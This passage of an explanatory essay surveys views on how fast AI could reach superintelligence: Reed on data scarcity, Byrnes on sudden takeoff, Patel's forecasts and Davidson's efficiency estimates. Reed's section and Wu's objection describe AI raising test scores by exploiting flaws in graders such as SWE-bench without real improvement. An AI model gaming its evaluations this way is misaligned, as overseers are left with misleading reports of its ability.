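Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, thinks the whole sequence underestimates the need for contact with the world. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he argues that no increase in data efficiency helps when the relevant data doesn't exist. Programmers leave a record of their work on sites such as GitHub, but negotiators and people raising money for startups leave mostly advice and commentary. Training on that is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

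Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

Davidson and Reed agree that AI will need this data, since Davidson's plan includes collecting it in the third phase. They disagree about how much companies can do beforehand. A new employee also starts without any record of the employer's business and creates the data by working there. A data-efficient AI could do the same, but it would have to be deployed first. Reed's main claim is that superintelligence in most fields can't arrive before that deployment.

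He has a stronger objection to the idea of developing the algorithm in isolation. To choose between two learning algorithms, researchers need problems to test them on, and simulated problems may reward the wrong one. Reed notes that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. An isolated AI could keep improving its scores while getting little better at real work. (The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.)

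Testing on a wide range of tasks makes this less likely, because an algorithm that exploits a flaw in one test usually won't exploit flaws in all of them. AI companies also have a large supply of real problems in their own research. Reed accepts that they benefit from being their own customers for coding. But he argues that simulated customers can't replace real ones, because nobody can know what customers want until real people make choices in a market.

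In an interview with Transformer, an AI publication, Reed also doubts that AI can learn AI research itself so quickly. The work includes running huge computing clusters, coordinating dozens of projects and making the chips, and much of the know-how exists only in people's heads. He thinks that even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, companies would need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. These delays could add several years.

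A software intelligence explosion needs few new chips, so chipmaking matters less here, but running clusters and choosing research directions still matter. Reed suspects that automated researchers will be worst at inventing new paradigms. If closing the gap requires a new paradigm, his doubt applies to the most important step in Davidson's argument.

### Scarce experts and slow cars

Peter McIntyre's experience of building RL environments supports the view that producing data takes time. He told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods, and that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". The best specialists are also scarce.

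This is direct evidence about the first phase, when AI still learns inefficiently and companies need good environments to automate research, but it is weaker evidence about the third phase. People learn from messy experience, so a system that learned as they do would rely less on specialists and carefully prepared material.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite self-driving cars to warn about the last phase. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. As the publication Transformer describes their argument, self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but they took decades because safety and practical limits slowed every round.

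Better data efficiency would remove part of that delay. A car that learned from 20 hours of practice would not need millions of miles before each improvement. But a company would still have to show that the car was safe. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles, a new system would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before its makers could be 95 percent confident that its rate was lower. Faster learning wouldn't reduce that number. Medicine and aviation have similar problems, while a mistake in a spreadsheet is usually easy to correct.

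The example therefore supports a slower third phase in dangerous work. It is a weak objection to the claim that automated researchers would find a better algorithm, because they can experiment on their own software without endangering anyone.

### Byrnes on a sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects the gap to close in a very different way. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that human intelligence relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning system. Its design has to fit in the genome, and people have used it to invent farming, science and computers without needing an upgrade for each.

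Byrnes thinks that once a new approach based on this algorithm starts doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. He thinks the change would take two years at most, and perhaps almost no time, because one training run could take a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent.

He expects so little warning because a brain-like system, unlike a language model, would not become useful early by imitating human text. It would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero worked up from random moves, and would look unimpressive for most of that time. By the time it could do useful intellectual work, most of the difficult problems would be solved. More neurons, faster hardware and copying would then take it well beyond people.

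This takeoff would not need AI to automate AI research. Byrnes accepts that self-improvement could speed it up, but he expects people to find the algorithm, using language models as tools comparable to search engines or programming libraries. In 2025 he estimated that human-level AI of this kind was probably 5 to 25 years away.

The case is strong that such an algorithm exists, since people must be using something, but weaker on how suddenly anyone would get it to work. Byrnes admits that technologies with great profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that people could have achieved years earlier. He answers that some simple ideas take a long time to find, and suggests that the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might have an elegant proof that everyone had missed. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. That makes his comparison of AI systems with search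 engines look out of date, though it doesn't settle how simple the brain's algorithm is.

A discussion under his essay was about whether AI needs to learn as people do. Byrnes described how someone who expects language models to reach human level might have an AI learn to run a restaurant. Developers would collect emails and files from successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners don't need to do this, and it can be slow or expensive, or impossible if the data doesn't exist.

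A commenter agreed that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on the speed of takeoff, because AI systems could do this research themselves. People would also benefit from preparing training material for hard tasks, especially if an AI could learn something once and share it with every copy. Restaurant work would probably be easy enough that a capable AI wouldn't need such material.

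Byrnes granted that the method of learning wouldn't matter much if such projects were always as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning. So he and the commenter disagree about how often the data is hard to get, as do Reed and Davidson. Byrnes added that data efficiency can be a misleading idea, since people often do things nobody has done before, for which there are no examples. The commenter replied that one can still compare how much AI and people learn from the experience they have.

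### Patel's change of mind

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described the AI companies' plan as first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He left open whether systems without human-level data efficiency could do that, and complained that people either dismissed the possibility or assumed that "God pops out the other end".

Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel was forecasting that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

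Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Patel concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open new fields, but notes that it solved the problem without that ability.

Patel thinks this kind of skill is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of proved conjectures may not help them much. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models better, and can use a trick that nobody understands. Patel reports a friend's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many of the ideas behind it were already known. Finding useful combinations of known ideas takes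 persistence and wide reading, which AI has.

Use of AI in research has also grown quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

None of this is evidence that AI has become more data-efficient. Patel changed position on whether data-hungry systems could do AI research, but still said in late November that GPT-6 couldn't work as a video editor. The forecast assumes that a narrow ability to improve AI is enough to produce the general ability to learn.

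Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that captures what they want and that AI can't cheat on. This takes data and test environments, and Wu considers it most of the work of building human-level AI.

Patel replied that good measures already exist, including a model's loss on text it has not seen, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity after reading only what people had written by 1700. A general improvement should show up on many of these measures.

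Patel's reply is convincing for data efficiency in particular, because researchers can measure it directly, either by how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games or by its loss after training on a fixed amount of text, as in Slowrun. Automated researchers could run thousands of small contests of this kind. Wu's objection is stronger for skills such as research taste, which have no quick test, and a method that wins a contest limited to 100 million training tokens may not help with anything else.

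Patel points out that public text collections improved mainly through better filtering and machine-written text, which AI researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. This applies to pre-training, but not to the data from the hundreds of specialists per skill that Patel described in June. Automated researchers would still have to find a replacement for those specialists or a way to learn from far fewer of them.

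### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Training runs would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion, so algorithms that help mainly in large runs would add much less to progress than they did in the past. Davidson warned in his September essay that if software progress were half as fast with fixed compute, r would be half as large, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion.

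Davidson looked at this again in November and concluded, based on how companies measure progress, that the effect is probably small. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient.

Part of that gain comes from the larger run. To exclude that part, the company should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting smaller model, the gain is only 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks companies probably make such comparisons every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so the two methods give similar results.

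The correction can still matter when r is close to the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.5-fold gain is about three quarters of a 3.3-fold gain. The same correction would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. These figures are only illustrative, and Davidson asks companies to publish the real ones. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an explosion occurs 49 percent of the time, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty.

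Automated researchers would also face a practical problem if many of them shared a fixed supply of chips, as Davidson and James Tillman discuss in a November podcast from Forethought. Each would have little computing power for experiments, and might reject an idea as good as the transformer because it showed little benefit in a small test.

This might be less of a problem in a search for human-level data efficiency, because the goal is to learn from little data. Researchers could test a method on the full 200 million tokens that a person takes in. Even if the network had as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the compute used for Grok 4 would be enough for more than 2,500 such tests, each making one pass through the data. But if the method needed 4,000 times as much calculation per token, as with EfficientZero V2's imagined practice, the same compute would not be enough for even one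 test.
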